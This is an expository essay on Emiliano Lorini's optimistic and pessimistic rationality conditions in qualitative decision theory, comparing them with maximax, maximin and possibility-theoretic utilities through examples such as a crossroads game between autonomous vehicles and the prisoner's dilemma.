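# Optimistic and Pessimistic Rationality: Never Choosing What One Judges Better Left Unchosen

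## Choosing without probabilities

Emiliano Lorini (2021) formulated optimistic and pessimistic rationality in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*. Both are conditions on the choices of an agent who can rank possible outcomes from worst to best but cannot say how probable they are. Under either condition, a rational agent never chooses an action when, by her own ranking, not choosing it is better. An optimist judges each option by its best plausible outcome, and a pessimist by its worst.

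The two conditions belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. Most of the field assumes she has more information than these conditions require. In the standard account, she assigns each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, a number for how much she values it. She multiplies the two for each outcome, adds the products to get the action's expected utility, and chooses the action whose expected utility is highest. The calculation needs a probability for every outcome. The sizes of the utilities must also be meaningful, because a large enough gain can make up for a small chance of getting it.

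An agent may be able to rank the possible circumstances by plausibility without being able to assign them probabilities. Or she may have only a list of circumstances, with no grounds for thinking one more plausible than another. Maximax and maximin, the two best-known rules for choosing without probabilities, require only such a list. Lorini's agents also have a plausibility ranking.

### Maximax and maximin

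Suppose a hiker has to reach a village across a river. She can ford the river, take a path to a footbridge, or walk round by the road. The river may be low or high, and she has no idea which. The table ranks the results for her from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | River low | River high |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 4 | 0 |
| Footbridge | 3 | 1 |
| Road | 2 | 2 |

Maximax is the rule of choosing an action whose best outcome is at least as good as that of any other. The best outcomes here are 4 for the ford, 3 for the footbridge and 2 for the road, so a hiker who follows maximax fords the river. Maximin is the rule of choosing an action whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of any other. The worst outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, so a hiker who follows maximin takes the road. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the rank of what action a leads to in circumstance s:

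- maximax: choose an a such that max_s u(a, s) ≥ max_s u(b, s) for every action b;
- maximin: choose an a such that min_s u(a, s) ≥ min_s u(b, s) for every action b.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in work from 1939 through his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. He borrowed from game theory the idea of an opponent who sees the agent's choice and then picks the circumstance that is worst for her. Maximax belongs to a family of rules that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in a discussion paper of February 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Hurwicz scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Putting all the weight on the best case gives maximax, at one end of the family, and putting it all on the worst case gives maximin.

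With weights between the two extremes, the choice depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. With equal weights, all three of the hiker's options score 2, since the ford gets (4 + 0)/2, the footbridge (3 + 1)/2 and the road (2 + 2)/2. If a successful fording is assigned 10 instead of 4, the order of the six results stays the same, but the ford scores 5 and wins. Maximax and maximin give the same answers under either numbering, because the best and worst entries in each row stay best and worst under any renumbering that preserves the order. An agent who can only rank the results can therefore still use both rules.

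### From decision criteria to a logic of attitudes

In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers took up rules of this sort under the name of qualitative decision theory, partly for practical reasons. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) mentions the need for decision methods that require little computation and the wish to make agents easier to specify. Specifying an ordering requires less information than using expected utility, for which a designer has to find a probability and a utility for everything that matters to the agent.

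It was less clear whether rules that don't use probabilities were any good, and one way to find out was to study what behaviour each rule can produce. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) gave two axioms on choice behaviour that characterise maximin. They modelled their theorem on Leonard Savage's result for expected utility, which starts from conditions on an agent's choices and derives probabilities and utilities that explain them. A sequel, *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria*, has a corresponding theorem for maximax.

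Another line of work from the same years bears more directly on Lorini's conditions. Even a qualitative theory can require the agent to measure preference and uncertainty on a common scale, so that she can weigh "rather good" against "rather unlikely". Perny (2013) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. One, which he finds in papers by Boutilier, by Tan and Pearl, and by Brafman and Tennenholtz, is to compare actions only by their consequences in the most plausible circumstances. The agent uses plausibility to select the circumstances and preference to compare the consequences, so she never trades one against the other.

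Lorini built this idea into a formal logic, the Dynamic Logic of Cognitive Attitudes, which gives exact truth conditions for statements about what several agents know, believe, desire and prefer. A first version, the 2019 conference paper *Reasoning about Cognitive Attitudes in a Qualitative Setting*, covered these four attitudes but could not express that an agent chooses an action. The journal version, which Cambridge University Press published online in April 2021, added choice, along with operators for changes of belief and desire. The two rationality conditions depend on the addition of choice because they concern the actions an agent chooses.

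### Worlds, plausibility and desirability

The logic describes agents using worlds. A world is a complete way things could be, including what every agent does. Two worlds may therefore be identical except that an agent stops in one and continues in the other.

An agent's information set contains all the worlds she cannot rule out, and she knows whatever holds in all of them. Lorini makes the usual idealising assumptions that the actual world is always in the information set and that the agent has the same information set at every world in it. She therefore knows only truths and is never mistaken about what she knows and does not know.

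The agent has two rankings of the worlds in her information set, one by how plausible she finds them and the other, her desirability ranking, by how much she wants them. Each ranking compares every pair of worlds in the set and allows ties. She does not compare worlds she has already ruled out. The numbers attached to the desirability ranking, as in the hiker's table, show only order. A world at 2 is better than a world at 1, but there is no fact about how much better.

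The plausible worlds, or belief set, are the worlds in the information set that the agent finds most plausible. If u ≼ v means that v is at least as plausible as u, then a world v in the information set is a plausible world when u ≼ v for every u in that set. The agent believes whatever holds in all the plausible worlds. Her beliefs, unlike her knowledge, can be false, because the actual world is in the information set but may not be one of the plausible worlds.

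Under this definition, an agent with an infinite information set might have no plausible worlds, because for every world there could be a more plausible one. The agent would then count as believing everything, including contradictions, since any statement holds in every member of an empty set. Lorini's basic logic permits this, but it cannot happen with finitely many worlds, as in the examples that follow.

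Lorini keeps the two orderings independent, so how much an agent wants a world has no bearing on how plausible she finds it, and vice versa. He takes this assumption from classical decision theory, where probabilities and utilities are also independent, and defends it as normative because the logic describes ideal agents, not the biases of real people. The assumption excludes wishful thinking, so an agent in the model may believe something she would like to be true, but never because she would like it to be true.

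Lorini also describes a wishful thinker in the same framework. Her plausible worlds would always lie either entirely among her most desired worlds or entirely among her least desired. An agent strongly desires something if she ranks every world where it holds above every world where it does not. It follows that a wishful thinker believes whatever she strongly desires, unless she already believes the opposite. Lorini leaves the study of such agents for later work.

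Lorini's optimist and pessimist can have exactly the same beliefs and desires. They differ in which of the plausible worlds they consider when they compare two options. In ordinary speech, "optimistic" and "pessimistic" often describe beliefs instead, so that an optimist is someone who expects things to go well.

### The crossroads game

Lorini's own example will serve throughout. Two agents, which he imagines as mobile robots or autonomous vehicles, meet at a crossroads. Each can continue or stop. They choose at the same moment, only once, and neither need know what the other believes or wants. An agent that stops loses time. If both continue they collide, and then both lose time. The only way for an agent to lose no time is to continue while the other stops. (In one passage Lorini's prose has the agent that continues losing time to the agent that stops. The formula it is meant to paraphrase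 has it the right way round, as does his introduction.)

A world in Lorini's sense would also include facts other than the agents' actions, such as the weather at the crossroads, but the example needs only four worlds, one for each combination of actions. In the example, neither agent can rule out any of the four. Part of this follows from a general constraint in the logic, that no agent's choice can take away another agent's choice. If an agent thinks it possible that she continues and possible that the other continues, her information set must therefore contain a world where both do.

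Lorini assumes that each agent strongly desires to lose no time and strongly desires to avoid a collision. These two assumptions fix most of the ranking. Take the first agent:

1. She loses no time in just one world, the one where she continues and the other stops. Since she strongly desires to lose no time, that world is above the other three.
2. A collision happens in just one world, the one where both continue. Since she strongly desires to avoid it, that world is below the other three.
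3. In the remaining two worlds she stops, and so loses time without a collision. They lie between the best world and the worst.

Nothing in the assumptions says how the two middle worlds compare with each other. The first agent might mind waiting more if the other agent waits too, or she might mind it less. The example treats them as level, which is a simplification added to Lorini's game. Her desirability ranking is then:

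| | Other continues | Other stops |
|---|---|---|
| She continues | 0 | 2 |
| She stops | 1 | 1 |

Likewise, the second agent assigns rank 2 to continuing while the first stops, 1 to stopping, and 0 to a collision.

Lorini stipulates that an agent's beliefs about the other do not depend on what she does, because these are the beliefs she has just before choosing, when her own action is still open. If the first agent finds it plausible that she continues and the other stops, then she also finds it plausible that both stop. The plausible worlds therefore fill whole columns of the table. If she believes that the other will continue, only the left column counts; if she believes that the other will stop, only the right column counts; and if she has no belief on the matter, both count.

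In the first two cases, both rules give the same verdict. If she believes the other will stop, continuing gets her 2 and stopping gets her 1. If she believes the other will continue, continuing gets her 0 and stopping still gets her 1. The rules give different verdicts only when both columns count. Under maximax she then continues, because she could get 2, and under maximin she stops, because continuing could get her 0. These verdicts are only as reliable as the beliefs behind them, so an agent who wrongly believes that the other will stop can follow either rule faithfully and end in a collision.

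The agent ranks worlds, but she chooses an action, and each action is compatible with several worlds, some of which she may like much better than others. Maximax and maximin are two ways of using her ranking to find an action she may take. Lorini's conditions instead use her ranking to identify actions she must not take.

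## Comparing two options by their best or worst cases

To rank continuing against stopping, the first agent at the crossroads needs a way to compare sets of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls this step "preference lifting". Lorini offers an optimistic way and a pessimistic way to do it.

Any statement can be an option, so an agent can compare "I continue" with "I stop", or "we collide" with "it rains". An A-world is a world in her information set where A holds. We write u ≤ v when she finds v at least as desirable as u.

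- Optimistic assessment: A is at least as good as B if for every B-world there is an A-world at least as desirable. In symbols, for every u in B there is a v in A with u ≤ v.
- Pessimistic assessment: A is at least as good as B if for every A-world there is a B-world no more desirable. In symbols, for every v in A there is a u in B with u ≤ v.

In both cases A is better than B if B is not at least as good as A.

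At the crossroads, an optimist finds continuing better than stopping, because the world where she continues and the other stops is more desirable than either world where she stops. A pessimist finds stopping better, because the world where both continue and collide is less desirable than either world where she stops.

### Best and worst worlds

When both options have a best world, the optimistic condition amounts to comparing those two worlds. If the best A-world is at least as desirable as the best B-world, it is at least as desirable as every B-world, and the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds, some A-world is at least as desirable as the best B-world, and the best A-world is at least as desirable as that one. The same reasoning applies to the pessimistic condition and the worst worlds. With d(w) for the rank of world w, A is at least as good as B

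- for an optimist, when max_{v in A} d(v) ≥ max_{u in B} d(u);
- for a pessimist, when min_{v in A} d(v) ≥ min_{u in B} d(u).

An option with infinitely many possible worlds may have no best one. Suppose option A gives the agent some odd number of coins and option B some even number. She can't rule out any of these numbers, and she always wants more coins. Lorini's condition still ranks the options. For every world in either option, the other has a world with more coins, so an optimist finds A and B equally good. She finds A better than a third option that pays at most a million coins, because some worlds in A pay more.

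Comparing least upper bounds would also give an answer in such cases, but not always the same one. Suppose the A-worlds have ranks 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the only B-world has rank 1. Both options have a least upper bound of 1, but no A-world is as desirable as the B-world, so an optimist in Lorini's sense finds B better.

### Leaving out implausible worlds

So far the agent has considered every world she cannot rule out, however implausible. Lorini calls a preference "realistic" if she considers only the worlds she finds plausible. The two conditions are the same for realistic preferences, except that both the worlds to match and the worlds that match them must be plausible.

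This restriction can reverse a ranking. The table shows how the first agent's worst and best ranks for each action depend on which worlds she considers.

| Worlds considered | Continuing (worst, best) | Stopping (worst, best) | Pessimist prefers | Optimist prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole information set | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | Stopping | Continuing |
| Plausible worlds, if she believes the other will stop | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Continuing | Continuing |
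| Plausible worlds, if she believes the other will continue | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Stopping | Stopping |

A pessimist's ranking reverses when she believes that the other will stop, because no plausible world then contains a collision, and an optimist's reverses when she believes that the other will continue. A pessimist who considers only her most plausible worlds therefore ignores any disaster, such as a collision, that she finds even slightly less plausible than those worlds.

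Lorini's conditions on choice use the realistic versions, so "optimistic comparison" and "pessimistic comparison" will mean these from now on.

### Any two options are comparable

Suppose A is not at least as good as B by the optimistic comparison. Then there is a plausible B-world u such that no plausible A-world is at least as desirable as u. Since the desirability ranking compares every pair of worlds, u is more desirable than every plausible A-world. So for every plausible A-world, u is a plausible B-world at least as desirable, and B is therefore at least as good as A.

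Suppose A is not at least as good as B by the pessimistic comparison. Then some plausible A-world v is less desirable than every plausible B-world. So for every plausible B-world, v is an A-world that is no more desirable, and B is again at least as good as A. Both proofs also work for the whole information set.

The comparisons are also transitive. If every C-world has a B-world at least as desirable, and every B-world has an A-world at least as desirable, then every C-world has an A-world at least as desirable. The pessimistic case is similar. An agent who uses one comparison throughout therefore can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates the danger of such a cycle with a stamp collector who pays a dealer ten cents for each exchange and keeps getting back the stamp she started with.

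These proofs make the strong assumption that there is a complete ranking of worlds. The same encyclopedia entry describes a person who may be unable to say whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or of one friend. If A held only in a world where the two acquaintances die and B only in a world where the friend dies, neither would be at least as good as the other.

### Combining options with "or"

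The worlds where "A or B" holds are the A-worlds and the B-worlds together. For an optimist, "A or B" is therefore exactly as good as the better of the two options, and for a pessimist it is exactly as good as the worse. To prove this for the optimist, suppose A is at least as good as B. Then for every B-world, some A-world is at least as desirable. The same is true for every A-world, since each is as desirable as itself. So A is at least as good as "A or B". Conversely, "A or B" is at least as good as A, because every A-world is also a world where "A or B" holds.

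The hiker's footbridge had results 3 and 1, and her road had 2 and 2. "Footbridge or road" has a best result of 3 and a worst of 1, so both an optimist and a pessimist rank it equal to the footbridge. The pessimist does so even though she could take the road and be sure of 2. She evaluates "footbridge or road" as if someone else might pick the route. This matters for Lorini's conditions because not choosing an action means choosing one of the others.

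So adding possibilities to an option can never make it worse for an optimist or better for a pessimist. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility* (2013) finds the same contrast in possibility theory, which grades plausibility without probabilities. One axiom expresses attraction to uncertainty and its opposite expresses aversion to it, and the paper suggests that this may be why people call the two systems optimistic and pessimistic. It also warns that the names can be confusing, since a decision maker may not know whether she is an optimist or a pessimist.

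An option may also hold in no plausible world. "We collide" is such an option if the first agent believes that the other will stop. An optimist then ranks a collision below stopping, because no plausible collision is as desirable as the worlds where she stops. A pessimist ranks a collision above stopping, because the condition for a collision to be at least as good as stopping concerns every plausible collision, and it holds automatically when there are none. The reverse condition requires a plausible collision, so it fails. Two options that both lack plausible worlds are ranked equally.

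No sensible person would rank a collision first for this reason. The problem does not arise for the agents' actions at the crossroads, because continuing and stopping each hold in at least one plausible world. Anyone who applies the pessimistic comparison to other actions has to check that each of those actions also holds in at least one plausible world.

### Preferring something to its negation

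Lorini also defines what it is for an agent to prefer a single thing: she prefers A if she finds A better than not-A. Over the whole information set, this comes to the following:

- an optimist prefers A if some A-world is more desirable than every world where A is false;
- a pessimist prefers A if some world where A is false is less desirable than every A-world.

Lorini's logic defines desire separately. An agent desires A if A is false in all her least desirable worlds. In his view, she finds nothing attractive in those worlds, so desiring A means finding something attractive in every world where A holds. He shows that if there is at least one least desirable world, an agent desires A if and only if she prefers A to not-A when she assesses the whole information set as a pessimist.

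To see why, let m be a least desirable world. If the agent desires A, then no A-world is least desirable, so A is false in m and every A-world is more desirable than m, as the pessimistic preference requires. Conversely, if some world where A is false is less desirable than every A-world, then no A-world is least desirable, so she desires A.

The equivalence fails if there is no least desirable world. The agent then desires every statement, including "it rains or it does not rain", because no statement can be true in a least desirable world if there isn't one. But a pessimist cannot prefer "it rains or it does not rain" to its negation, because there is no world where the statement is false.

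Desire in this sense is a weak condition. At the crossroads, the first agent desires that she lose time while the other passes, simply because this is not the collision. A pessimist also prefers this outcome to its negation, because the negation includes the collision, but an optimist does not, because the negation also includes the world where the first agent passes and the other waits. If an agent strongly desires something she considers possible but not certain, both the optimist and the pessimist prefer it to its negation, since every world where it holds ranks above every world where it does not.

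Philosophers had defined "good" by this kind of comparison long before. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan took "better" as the basic term of value theory. He defined "A is good" as "the existence of A is better than the non-existence of A" and "A is bad" as the reverse. He argued that "good" and "bad" could not be basic because they cannot express that one good thing is better than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 proposed the first complete systems of preference logic, the formal study of "better".

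Brogan was concerned with intrinsic value, not with what an agent wants, and his definition leaves open how to compare A with its absence when each could come about in many ways. On Lorini's account, whether A is better than its absence depends on the method of comparison. If the first agent has no belief about what the other will do, continuing is better than not continuing for an optimist and worse for a pessimist.

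*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) goes in the opposite direction from Brogan. It defines an agent's preference between two facts in terms of whether they motivate or demotivate the agent. The resulting preferences are strict partial orders, which never run in a circle but need not rank every pair.

### Other ways to rank sets of outcomes

Economists have asked how to rank sets of outcomes when only one outcome in each set will occur. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik 2001) surveys the answers. Suppose x is better than y, and chance decides between them. An agent who maximises expected utility ranks {x} above {x, y} and {x, y} above {y}, as long as both outcomes have positive probability. Maximin ranks {x, y} equal to {y}, and maximax ranks it equal to {x}. The maximax ranking also makes sense if the agent herself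 will choose from the set and cares only about what she ends up with, because she will pick x.

Maximin and maximax both violate dominance, the principle that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. A pessimist using maximin compares sets only by their worst outcomes, and so sees no improvement when someone adds a better one. An optimist using maximax likewise sees no harm in adding a worse one.

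Another principle, independence, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse their order. Barberà and colleagues report a result by Kannai and Peleg that, under dominance and independence together, only a set's best and worst outcomes matter. With three outcomes, x better than y and y better than z, the argument takes three steps:

1. By dominance, {x} is better than {x, y}. Add z to both, and by independence {x, z} is at least as good as {x, y, z}.
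2. By dominance, {y, z} is better than {z}. Add x to both, and by independence {x, y, z} is at least as good as {x, z}.
3. So {x, z} and {x, y, z} are equally good, and the middle outcome makes no difference.

Kannai and Peleg also proved that with six or more outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both principles. Lorini's two comparisons satisfy independence but only half of dominance.

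One rule that does satisfy dominance compares the worst outcomes first and uses the best outcomes to break ties. It violates independence. If higher numbers are better, the rule ranks {3} above {4, 2}, because 3 is better than 2. Add 1 to both sets, and their worst outcomes are now equal, so {4, 2, 1} wins because 4 is better than 3. (Barberà and colleagues list independence among the axioms that characterise this rule, but the example shows that the rule does not satisfy it.)

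Another approach ranks each set by its median outcome, or by the middle two if the number of outcomes is even. This takes account of outcomes that optimists and pessimists ignore. The median of {4, 3, 0} is 3, so it ranks above {2}, although a pessimist would rank it below. The median of {4, 1, 0} is 1, so it ranks below {2}, although an optimist would rank it above. But the median depends on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. If she divides the 0 in {4, 3, 0} into three slightly different bad outcomes, the median falls from 3 to one of them, and the set drops below {2}, even though its best outcome is still 4 and its worst is about as bad as before.

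### Grading plausibility

In Lorini's realistic comparisons, a world either is among the most plausible or counts for nothing. Possibility theory allows degrees in between. Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, give each world w that could follow from an action a plausibility π(w) and a desirability μ(w), both on a scale from 0 to 1. They then score the action in two ways, where n reverses the scale, for example n(x) = 1 − x:

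- pessimistic utility: the minimum over all w of max(μ(w), n(π(w)));
- optimistic utility: the maximum over all w of min(μ(w), π(w)).

An action gets a low pessimistic score only if some world is both bad and plausible, and a high optimistic score only if some world is both good and plausible. If every plausibility is either 0 or 1, the two scores are the lowest and highest desirability among the worlds with plausibility 1. Lorini's realistic comparisons use these two values. Amgoud and Prade also suggest using the optimistic score to break ties between actions with the same pessimistic score.

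*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) derives both utilities from axioms about choice. One axiom for the optimistic utility applies to bets that give the best outcome if an event occurs and the worst if it does not. Under this axiom, a bet on "A or B" is exactly as good as the better of a bet on A and a bet on B. Lorini's optimist treats "or" in a similar way.

Amgoud and Prade apply the two scores to an example from Boutilier. The sky is cloudy, and a person has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Cloudy skies bring rain with certainty λ, so rain has plausibility 1 and no rain has plausibility n(λ). Her top priority is to stay dry, and her other goal, not to be weighed down, has a lower priority σ. The entries in the table are desirabilities.

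| | Rain (plausibility 1) | No rain (plausibility n(λ)) |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | n(σ) | n(σ) |
| No umbrella | 0 | 1 |

Taking the umbrella has the same optimistic and pessimistic score, n(σ). Leaving it at home has a pessimistic score of 0, because rain is fully plausible and would soak her. Its optimistic score is n(λ). A pessimist takes the umbrella. An optimist leaves it if n(λ) is greater than n(σ), which means λ is less than σ. For example, if σ is 0.4, taking the umbrella scores 0.6. If λ is 0.7, leaving it has an optimistic score of 0.3, so the optimist takes it. If λ is 0.2, that score rises to 0.8, so she leaves it at home.

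By Lorini's optimistic comparison, she would take the umbrella in both cases. Rain is more plausible than no rain whenever λ is above 0, however small, so the only plausible worlds are rainy ones. If λ were 0, rain and no rain would be equally plausible, and Lorini's optimist would leave the umbrella at home. Amgoud and Prade's optimist changes her mind when λ reaches σ, so she has to compare how certain she is of rain with how much she minds carrying an umbrella. Lorini's agents never have to make that comparison.

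## The condition: never choose what is better left unchosen

Lorini's conditions on choice apply the optimistic and pessimistic comparisons to two options, choosing an action a and not choosing it. Not choosing a is the complement of a, and it covers every other action the agent might take. The agent is optimistically rational if she never chooses an action whose complement is better by the optimistic comparison, and pessimistically rational if she never chooses one whose complement is better by the pessimistic comparison.

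Lorini writes each condition as a formula. With play(a) for "she chooses a", ¬ for "not", and X ⪯ Y for "Y is at least as good as X", the formulas are:

- optimistic rationality: for every action a, play(a) → (¬play(a) ⪯_opt play(a));
- pessimistic rationality: for every action a, play(a) → (¬play(a) ⪯_pess play(a)).

In words, if she chooses a, then choosing a is at least as good as not choosing it. Written out in full, the conditions are these:

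- An optimist may choose a if, for every plausible world where she does not do a, there is a plausible world at least as desirable where she does.
- A pessimist may choose a if, for every plausible world where she does a, there is a plausible world no more desirable where she does not.

The formulas cover every action, but an agent does only one action in each world. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so only the action she chooses can make her irrational.

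Both conditions rule actions out, but neither tells the agent which remaining action to take. Suppose the first agent at the crossroads has no belief about what the other will do and, unlike in Lorini's example, considers a collision no worse than waiting. Three of her four worlds then have rank 1, and the world where she continues while the other stops still has rank 2. A pessimist may either continue or stop, because both actions could leave her at 1. The definition does not favour continuing, even though only continuing could get her 2.

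### Best and worst plausible worlds

When there are finitely many plausible worlds, both conditions have a simpler form:

- An optimist may choose a if and only if she does a in at least one of the best plausible worlds.
- A pessimist may choose a if and only if she does something other than a in at least one of the worst plausible worlds.

To prove the first, let m be a best plausible world. If she does a in m, then m is at least as desirable as every plausible world where she does not do a, so she may choose a. If she does a in none of the best plausible worlds, then she does something else in m, and no plausible world where she does a is as desirable as m. So she may not choose a.

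Let m be one of the pessimist's worst plausible worlds. If she does something other than a in m, then m is no more desirable than any plausible world where she does a, so she may choose a. If she does a in all the worst plausible worlds, then every plausible world where she does not do a is more desirable than m, so she may not choose a.

An optimist asks whether her action could lead to the best result she finds plausible, while a pessimist asks whether the worst result she finds plausible could also happen if she acted differently. A pessimist may choose an action that could lead to the worst result, as long as some other action could end just as badly.

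With infinitely many plausible worlds there may be no best one, so the simpler form no longer applies, but Lorini's definition does. Under it, an optimist with finitely many actions always has at least one she may choose. If she had none, then for each action a there would be a plausible world u(a) more desirable than every plausible world where she does a. Since there are finitely many of these worlds u(a), one of them is the most desirable. But she does some action c in that world, so u(c) is more desirable than it, which is a contradiction.

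Lorini's basic logic also allows an agent to have no plausible worlds. Both conditions then hold whatever she does, because they apply only to plausible worlds.

### The verdicts at the crossroads

In Lorini's version of the crossroads game, the first agent gets 2 if she continues and the other stops, 1 if she stops, and 0 if they collide. If the other agent may either continue or stop, all four worlds are plausible. In the only best world she continues and the other stops, so an optimist must continue. In the only worst world both continue, so a pessimist must stop. Maximax and maximin gave the same results.

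If she believes the other will stop, she must continue, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. If she believes the other will continue, she must stop.

### Beliefs about one's own action

In all these cases the agent finds it plausible both that she continues and that she stops, but Lorini's definitions do not require this. If she already believes that she will do a particular action, the conditions give verdicts that do not depend on what she wants.

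| | Optimist who chooses a | Pessimist who chooses a |
|---|---|---|
| She does a in every plausible world | Rational | Irrational |
| She does a in no plausible world | Irrational | Rational |

An optimist who does *a* in every plausible world may choose *a*, because there are no plausible worlds without *a* for her to match, but a pessimist may not, because she does *a* in all the worst plausible worlds. An optimist who does *a* in no plausible world may not choose it, because she does *a* in none of the best ones, but a pessimist may, because there are no plausible worlds with *a* for her to match.

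Suppose the first agent believes that she will stop and has no belief about the other agent. The plausible worlds are the two where she stops, both with rank 1. An optimist must now stop, although without the belief she had to continue. A pessimist must now continue, even though she wants above all to avoid a collision and the other agent may well continue too. The possible collision doesn't affect what she must do, because her belief that she will stop excludes it from the plausible worlds.

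An optimist's belief that she will take an action therefore makes it the only one she may rationally take. A pessimist who correctly believes that she will do a is irrational for doing it, even when a is her only option. For example, a vehicle whose brakes have failed can only continue, but under Lorini's pessimistic condition it is irrational for continuing.

Oddly, a pessimist who believes that she will choose rationally may do anything. If there were an action she may not choose, she would do it in every worst plausible world and so be irrational there. Because those worlds are plausible, she could not then believe that she will choose rationally.

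The conditions are unsuitable for many existing models of games. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a standard assumption in that literature that a player is uncertain only about the choices of others, never about her own. Under this assumption, every optimist would be rational and every pessimist irrational, whatever they did.

Lorini avoids the problem in the crossroads example by taking the agents' beliefs from the moment before they choose. Bonanno also prefers such beliefs, and cites several philosophers who think that an agent cannot deliberate about a choice while already knowing what she will choose, a view Isaac Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One objection is that most people are quite sure they will not jump out of a window. Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, replies that a person can have beliefs about what she will choose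 tomorrow, because tomorrow's decision is in effect another agent's. He wants to exclude only beliefs about the choice she is making now.

Bonanno notes that when beliefs are those a player held before choosing, she can have the same beliefs in two worlds but be rational in only one, because she acts differently in them. This is true of Lorini's agents. For example, an optimist with no belief about the other vehicle is rational in the worlds where she continues and irrational in those where she stops, although her beliefs and desires are the same in all four worlds.

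### The prisoner's dilemma

Even an agent who has no belief about what she will do may believe that her action and the other agent's go together. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Bonanno uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, which show only order, so they can serve as desirability ranks. For the first player they are:

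| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better in both columns, so cooperating is strictly dominated, which means that some other single action does better whatever the circumstances.

If all four worlds are plausible, an optimist must defect because she defects in the best world, which has rank 3. A pessimist must also defect because she cooperates in the worst world, which has rank 0.

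Now suppose she finds only two worlds plausible, the one where both cooperate and the one where both defect. She cooperates in the best plausible world, which has rank 2, so an optimist must cooperate. She defects in the worst, which has rank 1, so a pessimist must also cooperate. Both conditions now require cooperation, even though it is strictly dominated.

Bonanno discusses a player who believes that the other player will make the same choice she does, so she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Some have defended this belief by pointing to the symmetry of the game, or to cases where the players are identical twins. If a choice is rational whenever it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs, then her cooperation is rational, and anyone who disagrees must find fault with her beliefs. Bonanno compares her to the followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who predicted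 that God would take the elect up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Some of them quit their jobs and sold their homes, which was rational by the same definition even if their grounds for believing him were poor.

Beliefs of this kind also change what an agent must do at the crossroads. If the first agent believes that both vehicles will act alike, perhaps because they run the same software, the plausible worlds are a collision (0) and both stopping (1). She must then stop, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. If she believes instead that exactly one vehicle will stop, the plausible worlds are continuing alone (2) and stopping alone (1), and she must continue in either case. Two pessimists who each believe this would both continue and collide.

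### Why choice independence does not prevent this

The constraint that no agent's choice can take away another's, which Lorini labels C5, seems to exclude the belief that both players will act alike. C5 concerns combinations of actions, one for each agent. If someone's information set contains, for each action in a combination, a world where the corresponding agent performs it, then the set must also contain a world where all the agents perform their actions together.

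In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player cannot rule out the world where both cooperate or the world where both defect. She therefore considers it possible that she cooperates and possible that the second player defects. By C5, her information set must contain a world where she cooperates and the second player defects. By the same reasoning, it must contain a world where she defects and the second player cooperates, so it contains all four worlds.

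But C5 doesn't constrain how plausible she finds the four worlds. She may rank the two where both players act alike above the other two. Her information set then still contains all four worlds, as C5 requires, but only the top two are plausible, and the realistic comparisons cover only plausible worlds. If Lorini had used the comparisons over the whole information set, C5 would have been enough to make both an optimist and a pessimist defect.

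C5 does exclude knowledge that the two actions match. Bonanno describes a case in which the other player is a computer that copies the first player's choice. If the first player knew this and considered both of her own actions possible, her information set would contain only the two worlds where both players act alike, which violates C5. She can at most believe that the computer copies her. In Bonanno's version, she wrongly believes that the computer will defect whatever she does. Her plausible worlds then have rank 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so both of Lorini's conditions require her to defect, although she would have done better by cooperating.

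Stating the constraint about the game itself does not help either, because it then determines only what can happen, not what anyone finds plausible. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) states it this way for games that go on over time, requiring that agents can jointly choose a combination if each can choose her part of it.

### Keeping beliefs about others the same

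In the crossroads example, Lorini stipulates that an agent's beliefs about the other do not depend on her own action. This stipulation, his hypothesis φ5, does exclude the belief that both players will act alike. Let B̂(X) mean that X holds in at least one plausible world. For the first agent, φ5 consists of two equivalences:

- B̂(both continue) ↔ B̂(she stops and the other continues);
- B̂(she continues and the other stops) ↔ B̂(both stop).

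The second agent has a matching pair of equivalences. Each equivalence links two worlds in which the other agent does the same thing, so either both worlds are plausible or neither is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, φ5 rules out the belief that led to cooperation. If the world where both cooperate is plausible, so is the one where she defects and the other cooperates. If the world where both defect is plausible, so is the one where she cooperates and the other defects. All four worlds are then plausible, and both conditions require her to defect. She must also defect if she has a definite belief about what the other will do, because defecting gives her 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

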